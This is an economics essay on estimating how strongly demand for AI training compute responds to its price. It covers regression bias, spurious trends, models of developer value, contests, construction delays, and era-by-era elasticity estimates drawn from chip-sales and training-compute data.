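The formula still caps the elasticity at 4.5, unless at a constant price developers would have wanted less compute each year than the year before, which is hard to believe of the period since 2020. Demand at a constant price also can't have grown more than 5-fold a year, unless cheaper compute makes developers want less of it.

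It also helps in checking other people's assumptions. If the elasticities of 0.2 to 0.7 in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* applied to frontier training, demand at a constant price would have to have grown 3.9-fold to 4.7-fold a year. In that paper's model, a 1% rise in income raises demand for AI computing by 1.6% to 2%, so an economy growing 3% a year would add at most about 6% a year to demand. Almost all of the growth at a constant price would have to come from something particular to AI, such as better models or more willing investors.

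The answer also depends on whether to count shifts in demand that the falling price itself causes, as *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* does in its aggregate elasticity. If the elasticity is 1 without those shifts, demand at a constant price grew 3.5-fold a year. Suppose it would have grown only 2.4-fold a year if cheaper compute hadn't led developers to invent new ways of using it. Counting those inventions as part of the response to price then raises the elasticity to 2.

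### What a regression measures

An economist with yearly data would probably fit a line through the logarithms of price and compute. The demand equation is

$$\ln C_t=\alpha-\varepsilon\ln P_t+u_t$$

where α is a constant and u is the demand shift, which nobody observes. The slope of the fitted line, with its sign reversed, is the estimated elasticity:

$$\hat\varepsilon=-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ln P,\ln C)}{\mathrm{Var}(\ln P)}=\varepsilon-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ln P,u)}{\mathrm{Var}(\ln P)}$$

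The second expression comes from substituting the demand equation into the first. The estimate is right only if the price moves independently of the demand shift. Otherwise, its bias is minus the covariance of log price and the demand shift, divided by the variance of log price. *Instrumental Variables in a Market Model* (Arellano, 2014) derives the same result for a fish market, where u is people's taste for fish.

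The bias can be positive or negative. Over a decade, developers' demand for compute has trended up while its price has trended down, so the covariance is negative and the estimate is too high. If both trends are perfectly steady, the bias is a/d and the regression estimates ε + a/d, which equals the naive elasticity, g/d.

Over shorter periods, the bias often goes in the opposite direction. A surge in demand raises the price or slows its fall, so the covariance between u and the price is positive and the estimate is too low. The estimate can even be negative, which would mean that buyers want more when the price is higher.

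Henry Moore ran into this in 1914 when he related changes in price to changes in output. Larger output went with lower prices for crops but with higher prices for pig iron, and Moore called the pig iron result a new kind of demand law. As *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* (2025) recounts, the economist Philip Wright objected the following year that rainfall shifts the supply of crops but shifts the demand for iron, because it affects business conditions. Moore's line for crops might well be a demand curve, but his line for iron was probably closer to a supply curve.

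The size of this bias depends on how much each curve moves. Let ψ be the elasticity of supply, the percentage rise in the quantity sellers offer when the price rises by one percent. If demand and supply shift independently, and demand shifts make up a fraction w of the total variance of the shifts, then working through the algebra gives

$$\hat\varepsilon=(1-w)\,\varepsilon-w\,\psi$$

The estimate equals the true elasticity when only supply shifts (w = 0) and the negative of the supply elasticity when only demand shifts (w = 1). This is an exact version of Working's rule that the fitted line depends on which curve varies more. If the true demand elasticity is 1 and the supply elasticity is 0.5, the estimate is 0.25 when supply and demand shifts contribute equally to the variance and −0.2 when demand shifts contribute 80% of it.

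Recent chip sales look like a case of this. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew at a rate of roughly 6-fold a year in 2023, although performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but the computing power sold has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Sales grew fastest when the price of computing power was hardly falling. Dividing the change in the growth rate of sales by the change in the rate of price decline gives an elasticity of about −2. The number means little, because the periods don't line up exactly and the sales include chips for running models as well as training them. The most likely explanation is that the rush to buy chips after ChatGPT came before a cheaper generation was available.

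If we know the direction of the bias, the estimate still bounds the elasticity. When demand and price trend in opposite directions, the regression gives an upper bound. MacKay and Miller (2025), in *Estimating Models of Supply and Demand*, prove that assumptions about how demand and cost shocks move together can bound the effect of price, and that strong enough assumptions can identify it exactly.

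Errors in the compute estimates can also bias the elasticity, depending on how analysts calculated the price. As Arellano points out, random errors in the measured quantity cause no bias if they are unrelated to the price. They are unrelated when an analyst estimates a run's cost from its compute, but not when the cost comes from company accounts. In that case, because price is cost divided by compute, overestimating a run's compute by 50% makes its price per FLOP look a third lower. The error then looks like movement along a demand curve with an elasticity of 1, so larger errors pull the estimate closer to 1, whatever the true elasticity is.

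### Why a close fit proves little

A regression of compute on the price of AI chips would probably fit very well, but that wouldn't be good evidence that one caused the other. Any two series that grow or shrink steadily over time will fit each other well because, as *On spurious regressions with trending variables* (2016) explains, each is correlated with time. For example, compute since 2020 would fit the age of a developer's chief executive about as well as it would fit chip prices.

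Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, tested how often this misleads people. They generated pairs of unrelated random walks, series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step, and regressed one on the other. The standard test found a relationship in about three-quarters of cases, when it should have found one in about 5%. Random walks have no built-in trend, so the problem is worse for series that do, such as compute and its price.

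Using logarithms doesn't protect against this. *Spurious Regression* (Ventosa-Santaulària, 2009) describes a deliberately absurd regression by Charles Plosser and William Schwert of the logarithm of national income on the logarithm of the cumulative number of sunspots. The relationship was statistically significant, with an R² (the share of variation the fitted line accounts for) of 0.82. Because both variables are in logarithms, the slope is formally the elasticity of national income with respect to cumulative sunspots.

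More data can make the estimate more misleading. If two unrelated series each follow a steady trend, the regression slope converges to the ratio of the two trends as the sample grows, and R² approaches 1. For compute and its price, that ratio is the naive elasticity. A researcher with decades of data could therefore get a precise, highly significant estimate of 4.5 even if developers ignored price.

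Granger and Newbold recommended also running the regression on changes from one period to the next, which removes steady trends. They cite a study of British consumption from 1947 to 1962 in which the explanatory variables seemed to account for 99% of the variation in its level, but none of the variation in its yearly changes. They warned that using changes doesn't always solve the problem. Adding a time trend to the regression is another common remedy, but Ventosa-Santaulària reports that this can fail when the trends change pace partway through. Removing the trends creates a further problem for compute, because it leaves the short-run movements in which surges in demand affect the price.

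### A market with a known elasticity

A hypothetical market with a true elasticity of 1 can show both errors. In ordinary years, the price halves and demand at a constant price grows 2.5-fold. Every second year, demand surges 5-fold and sellers respond by leaving the price unchanged. Because the elasticity is 1, the quantity of compute equals demand at a constant price divided by the price.

| Year | Demand at a constant price | Price | Compute |
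|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 2 (surge) | 12.5 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 3 | 31.25 | 0.25 | 125 |
| 4 (surge) | 156 | 0.25 | 625 |
| 5 | 391 | 0.125 | 3,125 |
| 6 (surge) | 1,953 | 0.125 | 15,625 |

On average, compute grows 5-fold a year, spending grows 3.5-fold and the price falls by a factor of 1.41, almost exactly as in the 2026 figures.

Regressing log compute on log price using only the last two columns gives an elasticity of 4.4, with an R² of 0.94. If the same pattern continues for 20 years, R² rises to 0.99, but the estimate becomes slightly less accurate, rising to 4.6.

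Suppose the analyst knows about trending series and uses yearly changes instead. Compute grew 5-fold every year, whether the price halved or stayed the same, so the estimated elasticity is 0. Adding a time trend to the original regression also gives 0. The analyst might reasonably conclude that buyers ignore the price, when they actually buy twice as much whenever it halves. The estimate misses this because the surge in demand happened to offset the lack of a price cut in the years when the price didn't fall.

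The same method would have worked if the price had varied for a different reason. If demand at a constant price grew 3.5-fold every year, and the price halved every second year only because chipmakers released a new generation that often, compute would grow 7-fold in years when the price halved and 3.5-fold in the others. The regression on yearly changes would then give an elasticity of exactly 1. Average growth in compute, spending and price is practically the same in both markets. The analyst therefore has to find out why the price fell in some years and not in others to know whether the estimate from yearly changes is right.

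## What developers' incentives predict about the elasticity

The growth figures fit almost any elasticity, but a theory of what developers want can rule some values out. The simplest theory is that a developer chooses the compute C that maximizes V(C) − PC, where V(C) is what the trained model is worth to it in dollars and P is the price of compute. It keeps buying until one more unit adds only as much value as it costs, so V′(C) = P. Differentiating this condition gives

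$$\varepsilon=-\frac{V'(C)}{C\,V''(C)}$$

If 1% more compute lowers the value of the next unit by r percent, the elasticity is 1/r. The elasticity therefore depends on how quickly this value falls, not on how large it is. The naive elasticity of 4.5 would mean that 1% more compute lowers the value of the next unit by only 0.22%.

In the examples below, a unit of compute is 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer initially buys four units at $100 million each, spending $400 million in total, and then the price halves to $50 million per unit.

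### Value that grows as a power of compute

Suppose V = AC^b, with b between 0 and 1. Each extra unit is worth less than the last, but value never stops growing. Setting V′ equal to the price gives

$$C=\left(\frac{Ab}{P}\right)^{1/(1-b)}\qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{1}{1-b}$$

Demand is always elastic in this case. If b is 0.5 and A is $400 million, the fourth unit adds $107 million of value and the fifth adds $94 million, so at $100 million a unit the developer buys four. At $50 million a unit it buys 16 and spends $800 million, so the elasticity is 2.

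There is little direct evidence about b. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave professional translators one of 13 language models, or none, and found that ten times as much training compute raised their earnings per minute by 16%. That implies a b of about 0.065 and an elasticity of 1.07. Merali (2025), in a paper with the same title, ran a second experiment on more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, and found that ten times the compute cut the time a task took by about 6%. That implies a b of about 0.03 and an elasticity of 1.03, though a time saving of that size could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.31).

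These experiments measure what a better model is worth to a worker, but it could be worth much more to the developer, because a slightly better model can win over a rival's customers even if it saves each of them only a few minutes. The experiments also used short tasks, so they missed any work that only larger models can do at all.

A rough check suggests that developers do expect more. Under a power law, a developer profits most by spending a fraction b of a model's value on training it. If b were 0.03, the $3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on training compute in 2024 would make sense only if OpenAI expected the resulting models to be worth $100 billion. It may have expected that, but a larger b seems at least as likely.

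A power law is a reasonable guess over a limited range of compute. An elasticity of 4.5 would need an exponent b of 0.78, meaning ten times the compute makes a model six times as valuable. Neither experiment produced a result close to that.

An increase in A shifts demand, because it makes every amount of compute more valuable without changing the elasticity. If ε is 2, A has to grow only about 1.6-fold a year, alongside the falling price, to produce the 5-fold yearly growth in compute since 2020.

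### Value that grows with the logarithm of compute

If V = A ln C, each doubling of compute adds the same dollar value. The developer then buys C = A/P, so it always spends A and the elasticity is exactly 1. Suppose A is $400 million, so a doubling is worth $277 million. At $100 million per unit, the developer buys four units, because going to eight would cost another $400 million. If the price halves, the four extra units cost only $200 million, so the developer buys eight and still spends $400 million in total.

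Measures of capability look roughly logarithmic in compute. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by a steady 14 points a year since late 2024, while training compute has grown exponentially, though better algorithms account for part of the rise. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it.

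But that gives an elasticity of 1 only if every point of capability is worth the same amount of money. If each point multiplies a model's value by a constant factor, value is a power of compute and demand is elastic. Altman describes the value of linearly increasing intelligence as "super-exponential". In that case the exponent b would rise with scale and eventually pass 1. Each extra unit of compute would then be worth more than the last, and the developer would buy until it ran out of money or chips. Altman gives no figures, and OpenAI was using such claims to raise money.

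According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, the *GATE* model implies that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, a result Epoch AI calls dubious. Investors are unsure of the returns and prefer to scale up in steps.

### Value that approaches a ceiling

Suppose instead that a perfect model would be worth a fixed amount, and that the shortfall shrinks as C^(−k). Then V = M − AC^(−k), where M is the ceiling, and

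$$C=\left(\frac{kA}{P}\right)^{1/(1+k)}\qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{1}{1+k}$$

With k at 0.15, the elasticity is 0.87, so demand is now inelastic. When the price halves, the developer buys 7.3 units instead of four, and its spending falls from $400 million to $365 million.

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) derive the same formula for the compute that companies use to run their models. They chose this form of V because of scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls as it gets larger and trains on more data. Some error always remains because text is partly unpredictable. The rest is proportional to C^(−k) if the developer divides its compute well between a larger model and more data. Hao and Merrill list five pairs of published estimates for how fast error falls with model size and data, which imply a k between 0.10 and 0.18. If k is 0.15, using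 ten times the compute removes 29% of the avoidable error.

So we know k reasonably well, but it doesn't determine the elasticity, because a scaling law measures error and not dollars. Bornstein and Bedi in effect assume that each unit of error removed is worth the same. Hao and Merrill define quality as the inverse of avoidable error, so halving the error doubles quality. With k at 0.15, the elasticity depends on how a model's value rises with its quality or falls with its error:

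| Value to the developer | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| Proportional to the error removed | 0.87 |
| Proportional to the logarithm of quality | 1 |
| Proportional to quality | 1.18 |
| Proportional to quality squared | 1.43 |
| Proportional to the fifth power of quality | 4 |

Every row uses the same scaling law, so the differences between rows come entirely from the dollar value of lower error. That value is hard to measure because better models don't always produce better work. In Merali's second experiment, expert graders scored the models' own answers about half a point higher, on a seven-point scale, for each tenfold increase in compute. But when people used the models, the quality of their work didn't depend on which model they had, and in some cases they made the model's answer worse.

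A ceiling is realistic for a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, where a nearly perfect model leaves little improvement to pay for. It's less convincing for general models, because they keep gaining new uses as their error falls.

### A model that starts from customers

Hao and Merrill's model of a profit-maximizing developer replaces the assumed value function with customers who each require a minimum quality and pay nothing for an AI model below it. The developer is a monopolist that sells tokens, the short pieces of text its AI model produces. The number of customers whose minimum is close to q is proportional to q^(−(1+γ)), so γ controls how quickly new customers run out as AI models improve. At γ = −1, each equal increase in quality adds the same number of customers. At γ = 0, the total number of customers grows with the logarithm of quality, and at γ above zero it approaches a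 ceiling. The highest price the developer can charge for a token is proportional to the number of customers its AI model satisfies, and falls as the developer sells more tokens.

Quality depends on the model's size n and its training data d, which have to grow together. Quality rises as n^α, where α is about 0.3. Training takes 6nd operations, so doubling both size and data quadruples compute. The developer gets E operations per dollar, so the price of compute is 1/E dollars per operation.

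Hao and Merrill prove that the best n and d can't grow faster than E^(1/(1+αγ)). Compute therefore can't grow faster than the square of that, which caps the elasticity at 2/(1 + αγ). But the cap is loose, and Hao and Merrill expect that it can be tightened. Solving their profit formula for large E gives much lower elasticities:

| γ | Cap on the elasticity | Elasticity for large E |
|---|---|---|
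| −1 | 2.9 | 1.43 |
| 0 | 2 | about 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.87 |

A better model lets the developer sell more tokens at a higher price, so its profit before training costs rises with the square of the top token price. At γ = −1, this profit is proportional to quality squared, or C^0.3. At γ = 0, if chips do four times as many operations per dollar, the developer roughly doubles both the size of its model and its training data.

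Hao and Merrill conclude that at γ = 0, training has grown faster than a profit-maximizing developer would choose. But their cap of 4.1-fold a year applies to growth in dollars spent, and they compare it with growth in operations, which was 5-fold a year. Training costs grew 3.5-fold a year, which is under the cap. The cap is too loose for this to show that the spending was profitable.

A developer that has run out of training data can't increase d, the amount of data it trains on. Without more data, a larger model isn't worth training, so the developer uses the same amount of compute at any price. Its elasticity of demand is zero, and cheaper chips only lower its bill.

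The model is most useful for showing how hard it is to get a high elasticity from ordinary customer behaviour. Even at γ = −1, the most favourable case the model normally allows, the elasticity is below 1.5. An elasticity of 4.5 would require a γ of about −2.6, which would mean that each step up in quality attracts many more customers than the last.

### Budgets, targets and contests

Developers may not weigh value against cost so carefully. If a lab spends a fixed budget on compute, its elasticity is 1. A team within a lab probably does have a roughly fixed budget over a few months. Over several years, however, budgets grow, and cheaper compute may be one of the reasons.

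A developer might instead aim for a fixed level of capability, such as matching a rival's released model. If that takes four units of compute, the developer buys four at either price, so its elasticity is zero. This describes companies that want a model for a particular product better than it does frontier labs, whose target moves whenever a competitor releases something. Even with fixed targets, total demand can respond to price, because a lower price brings in developers that would otherwise have found the target too expensive and trained nothing.

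In a contest, developers compete for a fixed prize, such as leadership of the market. The standard model, which Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation*, solve for any number of rivals, gives each developer a chance of winning equal to its share of total compute. With n equal rivals and a prize worth v, each spends

$$PC=\frac{n-1}{n^2}\,v$$

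The formula for each developer's spending doesn't include the price of compute, so spending stays constant when the price changes and the elasticity is 1. For example, three developers competing for a $9 billion prize each spend $2 billion on compute. If the price halves, each still spends $2 billion but buys twice as much compute, and each still wins a third of the time.

The result is different if only one developer gets cheaper compute, as Google might from a better in-house chip. In the same model with three competing developers, one whose own price halves buys 2.2 times as much compute, and each of its rivals buys 28% less. Total compute rises by only 20%. One developer's response to its own costs is therefore a poor guide to how the industry would respond to cheaper chips for everyone.

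Frontier labs race each other, but it's hard to say how much of their spending is due to the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that divide their compute between research and customers, and finds that most of the pressure to go fast comes from the contest for a commercial prize. But Gan assumes that racing labs put half their compute into research and sets the strength of the contest to produce that figure, so the result is weak evidence about real labs.

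The fixed prize is the less realistic assumption, since leading a market for better models should be worth more. Suppose instead that the prize grows as the total compute of all rivals to the power b. The elasticity is then 1/(1 − b), the same as for a single developer. Rivalry still raises the amount of compute bought. At b = 0.5, three rivals together buy about 2.8 times as much as one developer would alone.

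### Waiting for cheaper chips

A developer can also put off a run until chips are cheaper. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, work out when a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline should buy its chips and start. Starting later means better chips but less time to use them. If operations per dollar improve at a rate g and the run lasts L years, a short delay improves the chips at rate g and uses up the remaining time at rate 1/L. The developer gets the most compute when the two are equal:

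$$L=\frac{1}{g}$$

With their estimate of hardware progress, a g of 0.28, the best length for a training run is about 3.6 years. Better algorithms are a much stronger reason to wait. The nine-month limit, for which Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months, is based on hardware improving 1.35-fold a year and algorithms 3-fold, so hardware makes up only about a fifth of the combined rate.

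The same reasoning applies to a developer without a deadline. Suppose a run would cost $500 million today and the price falls by a factor of 1.43 a year. Waiting six months would cut the cost to about $418 million. The delay is worthwhile if the later release loses the developer less than the $82 million saved. A university might well wait, but a frontier lab with competitors close behind probably wouldn't.

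Demand therefore depends on expected prices as well as current ones. If developers think a price cut is temporary, they bring runs forward, so they respond more strongly at first than they would to a permanent cut. If Nvidia announces that next year's chip will do twice as much per dollar, some developers postpone runs, and demand falls today even though the price hasn't changed. An analyst who looks only at current prices would mistake this for a demand shift. Waiting is also more attractive just before a new generation of chips than just after one, but these calculations leave that out because they assume smooth progress.

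Developers that rent chips should respond most to expected prices. Sevilla and colleagues point out that a renter that needs only a small part of the available capacity can wait until shortly before its deadline, then train briefly on a very large number of chips. An owner that did this would leave its chips idle for most of the year. Frontier labs mostly can't do this either, because they need too many chips at once.

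### Why the response takes years

All the elasticities derived so far assume that a developer can get the compute it wants at the going price, but larger amounts take longer to get. Epoch AI estimates that a developer can rent up to about $30 million of compute almost immediately, while buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year. A $3 billion investment usually requires a new data centre, which takes one to two years. An investment of around $300 billion would require chipmakers to build new factories, which takes four to five years. Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to the wait.

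The usual figure of two years for the largest data centres probably understates the delay. Epoch AI starts counting when satellite images or permits show that construction has begun and stops when the site first reaches a gigawatt of power. This leaves out the time the developer spent before construction finding a site, arranging power and raising money.

Because of these delays, developers commit to compute long before they know what it will cost or earn. Fortune (2026) reports how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, weighs this risk. Anthropic's revenue had been growing 10-fold a year, and if that continued, it could pass $1 trillion by the time new data centres were ready. But if Anthropic bought $1 trillion of compute a year and revenue reached only $800 billion, Amodei said, the company would go bankrupt. A lab in this position limits its orders to what it can afford if growth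 disappoints. A somewhat lower chip price lets it order more, but probably matters less than the revenue forecast.

Once a developer owns its chips, the price of new ones has little effect on how much it uses those it already has. In the earlier H100 example, electricity makes up only $0.15 of the $3.07 hourly cost. Most of the rest is interest and depreciation, which the owner bears even if the chip sits idle. The developer therefore keeps running its old chips if new ones become more expensive, and even if prices fall, it has to wait for new chips and for a building to put them in.

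A lab has some room to respond sooner by training for longer or by taking chips away from experiments and customers. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected that labs could keep training compute growing 5-fold a year for another one to two years by giving training a larger share of their chips, even if their total compute grew more slowly. A lab can therefore adjust the compute in a single run faster than its total compute, but only until it has no more chips to move.

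A simple way to model the delay is to assume that developers close a fixed fraction λ of the gap between the compute they have and the compute they want each year. The elasticity after t years is then

$$\varepsilon_t=\varepsilon\left[1-(1-\lambda)^t\right]$$

If the long-run elasticity is 1.43, as in Hao and Merrill's model at γ = −1, and developers close 30% of the remaining gap to their long-run demand each year, the elasticity is about 0.4 after one year, 0.7 after two and 1.2 after five. A price cut then lowers spending for the first three years and raises it from the fourth. The 30% is only an illustration, and the real response is probably less smooth, because a data centre provides no compute until its first buildings open.

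This year's training runs thus depend largely on the prices developers expected when they placed their orders. If the price falls at a steady rate, the delay doesn't affect the long-run trends. But a regression of yearly changes in compute on price changes in the same year could show almost no response, even if developers respond fully two years later.

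## Whether the estimate is stable across eras

The naive elasticity ranges from about 1 to nearly 30 depending on the period, so it does not measure a fixed feature of how developers respond to prices. The growth rate of training compute has changed several times since the 1950s, and those changes have rarely coincided with changes in how fast compute was getting cheaper.

### The estimate in each era

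*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates how fast training compute grew in each era, using 123 notable AI systems dating back to 1952. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimates the growth from 2010 to May 2024 among models that ranked in the top ten at release.

Price data are sparser. For 2010 to 2022, the table uses the long-run rate that Cottier and colleagues assumed for AI chips, a 1.38-fold increase in operations per dollar each year. For 2023 onwards, it uses Epoch AI's record of chip sales. Neither source covers the years before 2010, so the first row assumes that operations per dollar doubled about every two years, the rate at which the number of transistors on a chip doubles under Moore's law.

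If the price halves every 24 months and compute doubles every 21.3 months, as it did before 2010, the naive elasticity is 24/21.3, or about 1.1. The other rows use the same calculation.

| Era | Growth in compute per year | Yearly fall in price (factor) | Naive elasticity | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 1.5-fold | 1.41 (Moore's law) | 1.1 (0.8 to 1.4) | Sevilla and colleagues |
| 2010 to 2017 | 4.8-fold | 1.38 | 4.9 (3.0 to 6.6) | Sevilla and colleagues; Cottier and colleagues |
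| 2018 to 2022 | 4.2-fold | 1.38 | 4.5 (4.0 to 4.9) | Epoch AI; Cottier and colleagues |
| 2023 to mid-2024 | 5-fold | 1.06 | 28 (24 to 31) | Epoch AI |
| Mid-2024 to 2026 | 5-fold | about 2 | 2.3 (2.0 to 2.6) | Epoch AI |

The ranges cover only uncertainty about compute. They are 95% intervals in the first two rows and 90% intervals in the rest. Errors in the price matter most in the fourth row, where the price hardly moved. If operations per dollar grew 3% a year in that period instead of 6%, the naive elasticity would be 54.

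The data also don't match the eras exactly. The 4.8-fold figure comes from only 20 systems released between 2010 and 2016, and the 4.2-fold figure uses data up to May 2024. No published series measures training compute separately for the last two eras, so both rows use the 5-fold trend since 2020. The price data for the last row stop at the end of 2025.

All the prices are for chips, not for training as a whole. This is why the estimate in the 2018 to 2022 row is 4.5, while the same growth in compute gave 2.6 with Cottier and colleagues' estimates of training costs.

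A single estimate for the whole period does not show this variation. Epoch AI reports that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, though its regression table gives 4.7-fold. With the price falling by a factor of 1.38 a year, the naive elasticity is 4.6 using the first growth figure and 4.8 using the second.

### The jump around 2010

Around 2010, the doubling time of training compute fell from 21 months to less than six, but the price of compute kept falling at about the same rate. At the earlier elasticity of 1.1, the price would have had to fall fourfold every year to produce the new growth rate, and no record of chip prices shows a decline close to that.

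The estimated doubling time barely depends on when the new era is taken to begin. Sevilla and colleagues got 5.6 months when they started it in 2010 and 5.7 months when they started it in 2012, the year of AlexNet, an image-recognition system that made neural networks popular.

The price series could miss the switch to graphics chips. Researchers had trained neural networks on ordinary processors, but by 2010 they commonly trained large models on graphics chips, which did the same work for less money. Suppose the switch cut the cost of training to a tenth over five years, on top of the usual progress in chips. The price would then have fallen by a factor of 2.2 a year, and the naive elasticity for 2010 to 2017 would be 2.0 instead of 4.9. But a switch like this happens only once, and outside the very largest models, compute kept doubling about every six months until 2022, so cheaper hardware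 might explain part of the jump but not why the fast growth lasted.

A second break came in late 2015, when companies began training models such as DeepMind's AlphaGo. These models started two to three orders of magnitude above the existing trend. Chips did not become a hundred times cheaper that year, and Sevilla and colleagues think the likely cause was a drastic change in funding.

Epoch AI tentatively explains why growth at the frontier was so fast before 2018 and slower afterwards. Early experiments were small compared with the compute already available, so researchers could scale up quickly once they saw that larger models worked better. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters. If that is right, much of the growth before 2018 came from researchers catching up with what they could already afford, and the naive elasticity for those years is a poor measure of how they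 responded to falling prices.

### Sales grew fastest when prices stood still

The clearest evidence of a demand shift comes from 2023. Epoch AI lists what buyers spent on each kind of AI chip in every quarter from 2023 to 2025, and how much performance they got per dollar. That makes it possible to compare growth and prices over exactly the same dates:

| Change per year | First quarter of 2023 to second quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2024 to fourth quarter of 2025 |
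|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips | 4.8-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Performance per dollar | 1.05-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Computing power sold | 5.1-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Naive elasticity | 33 | 1.9 |

These rates compare single quarters, so they differ somewhat from Epoch AI's fitted trends of about 6-fold and 2.5-fold. In both versions, growth slowed just as prices began to fall quickly. With matching dates, the elasticity calculated from the changes in the two growth rates is about −1 instead of −2, which is still the wrong sign for a demand curve.

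Over the first five quarters of change, performance per dollar rose about 6% in total, while the computing power sold each quarter rose 7.6-fold. With an elasticity of 2, that drop in the price of compute would have raised sales by 13%, and with an elasticity of 4.5, by 32%. Even with the higher elasticity, sales would still have had to rise 5.7-fold because buyers wanted more compute at roughly the same price.

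The price hardly fell because most buyers were still buying the same chip. Nvidia's H100 and the similar H200 made up 70% of spending in the second quarter of 2024, and Epoch AI's price for them fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024. Blackwell chips, which offer nearly twice the performance per dollar, first appear in the data in the last quarter of 2024. They made up 20% of spending that quarter and 79% a year later. The average price therefore fell gradually over 2025, although the cheaper option had been on sale since the start of the year. Part of that decline reflects how quickly Nvidia could deliver Blackwell chips.

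The average also includes Nvidia's H20, a chip that most frontier developers had no reason to buy. Nvidia made it for the Chinese market, with reduced performance to satisfy US export rules, and it delivered only about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. It entered the data in early 2024 and pulled the average down. Without it, performance per dollar rose about 12% a year up to mid-2024 instead of 5%, and the naive elasticity falls from 33 to 14, which is still so high that demand must have shifted a great deal.

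The later period puts a tighter upper limit on the elasticity than the earlier one because the price fell more. If buyers' demand at a constant price didn't shrink after mid-2024, the elasticity of chip sales over those 18 months was at most 1.9. The long-run elasticity may be above this limit, since some buyers needed new data centres before they could use more chips.

### Chip sales and frontier training

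Most of the chips in these figures never trained a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI used 10% to 15%. Much of the rest was used to choose posts and advertisements for social media feeds, run smaller companies' models or serve cloud customers. The labs' share also includes chips used to answer users' questions.

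Sales also measure only new chips, while a training run can use every chip a developer already has, so growth in sales can slow sharply without an immediate slowdown in training. New chips take time to install, too. Buyers had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but only about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

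Frontier labs can also grow faster than the market for a while by taking a larger share of it. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can't keep growing much faster than the total.

OpenAI's own compute is a closer measure of training compute, although it includes the chips that serve customers. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosed electrical capacity that the company had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Its compute therefore grew about fourfold in both years, but the performance per dollar of newly bought chips rose 23% in 2024 and 91% in 2025.

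If OpenAI had an elasticity of 4.5 and no other reason to grow, its compute would have grown 2.5-fold in 2024 and 18-fold in 2025. Its compute instead grew a steady 4-fold each year, which looks more like the result of an expansion plan it had already settled on. This is only weak evidence against a strong response to price, because there are just two years of data and OpenAI signed many of its contracts well before the chips arrived.

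### Start dates, cut-offs and outliers

Some of the instability comes from which models analysts count and which start date they choose. All the estimates below use a price decline of a factor of 1.38 a year, so any differences between them come from the compute figures.

| Sample | Growth in compute per year | Naive elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 to top 20, 2010 to May 2024 | 5.2-fold to 5.4-fold | 5.1 to 5.3 |
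| Epoch AI's older definition of the frontier, same years | 3.7-fold | 4.1 |
| Top 10, 2010 to June 2020 | 6.9-fold | 6.0 |
| Top 10, 2018 to May 2024, without two AlphaGo systems | 4.2-fold | 4.5 |
| Top 10, 2018 to May 2024, with them | 3.3-fold | 3.7 |

The choice of cut-off barely changes the naive elasticity, which moved by less than 0.2 when Epoch AI tried every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20. The definition of a frontier model matters more. Epoch AI used to count a model as frontier if its compute was unusually high for its time, and using that rule lowers the estimate by about 1.

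Over short periods, the estimate depends heavily on the start and end dates. Sevilla and colleagues describe two earlier studies that used almost the same data. Amodei and Hernandez found that compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, which implies a naive elasticity of 7.6. Lyzhov added seven newer models and found a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020, which implies an elasticity of at most 1.1. For chip sales, the naive elasticity is 4.0 from the first quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025, but 2.1 if the series starts a year later.

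The two AlphaGo systems in the table, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, also show how an outlier can disappear when compute estimates are revised. Lyzhov's finding relied on an estimate that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI's current list puts the ratio at almost 500, because the estimate for AlphaGo Zero is now several hundred times lower. With the lower estimate, AlphaGo Zero was only the fifth-largest model in the list when it came out in 2017, which removes most of the reason for treating it separately.

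The estimate for the most recent era depends heavily on one company, xAI. In the same list, the geometric mean training compute of the five largest models released so far grew 4.1-fold a year between mid-2024 and September 2025. If performance per dollar doubled each year, the naive elasticity is 2.0. Without Grok 3 and Grok 4, growth drops to 1.8-fold a year and the naive elasticity to 0.9, which changes the estimate from elastic to inelastic.

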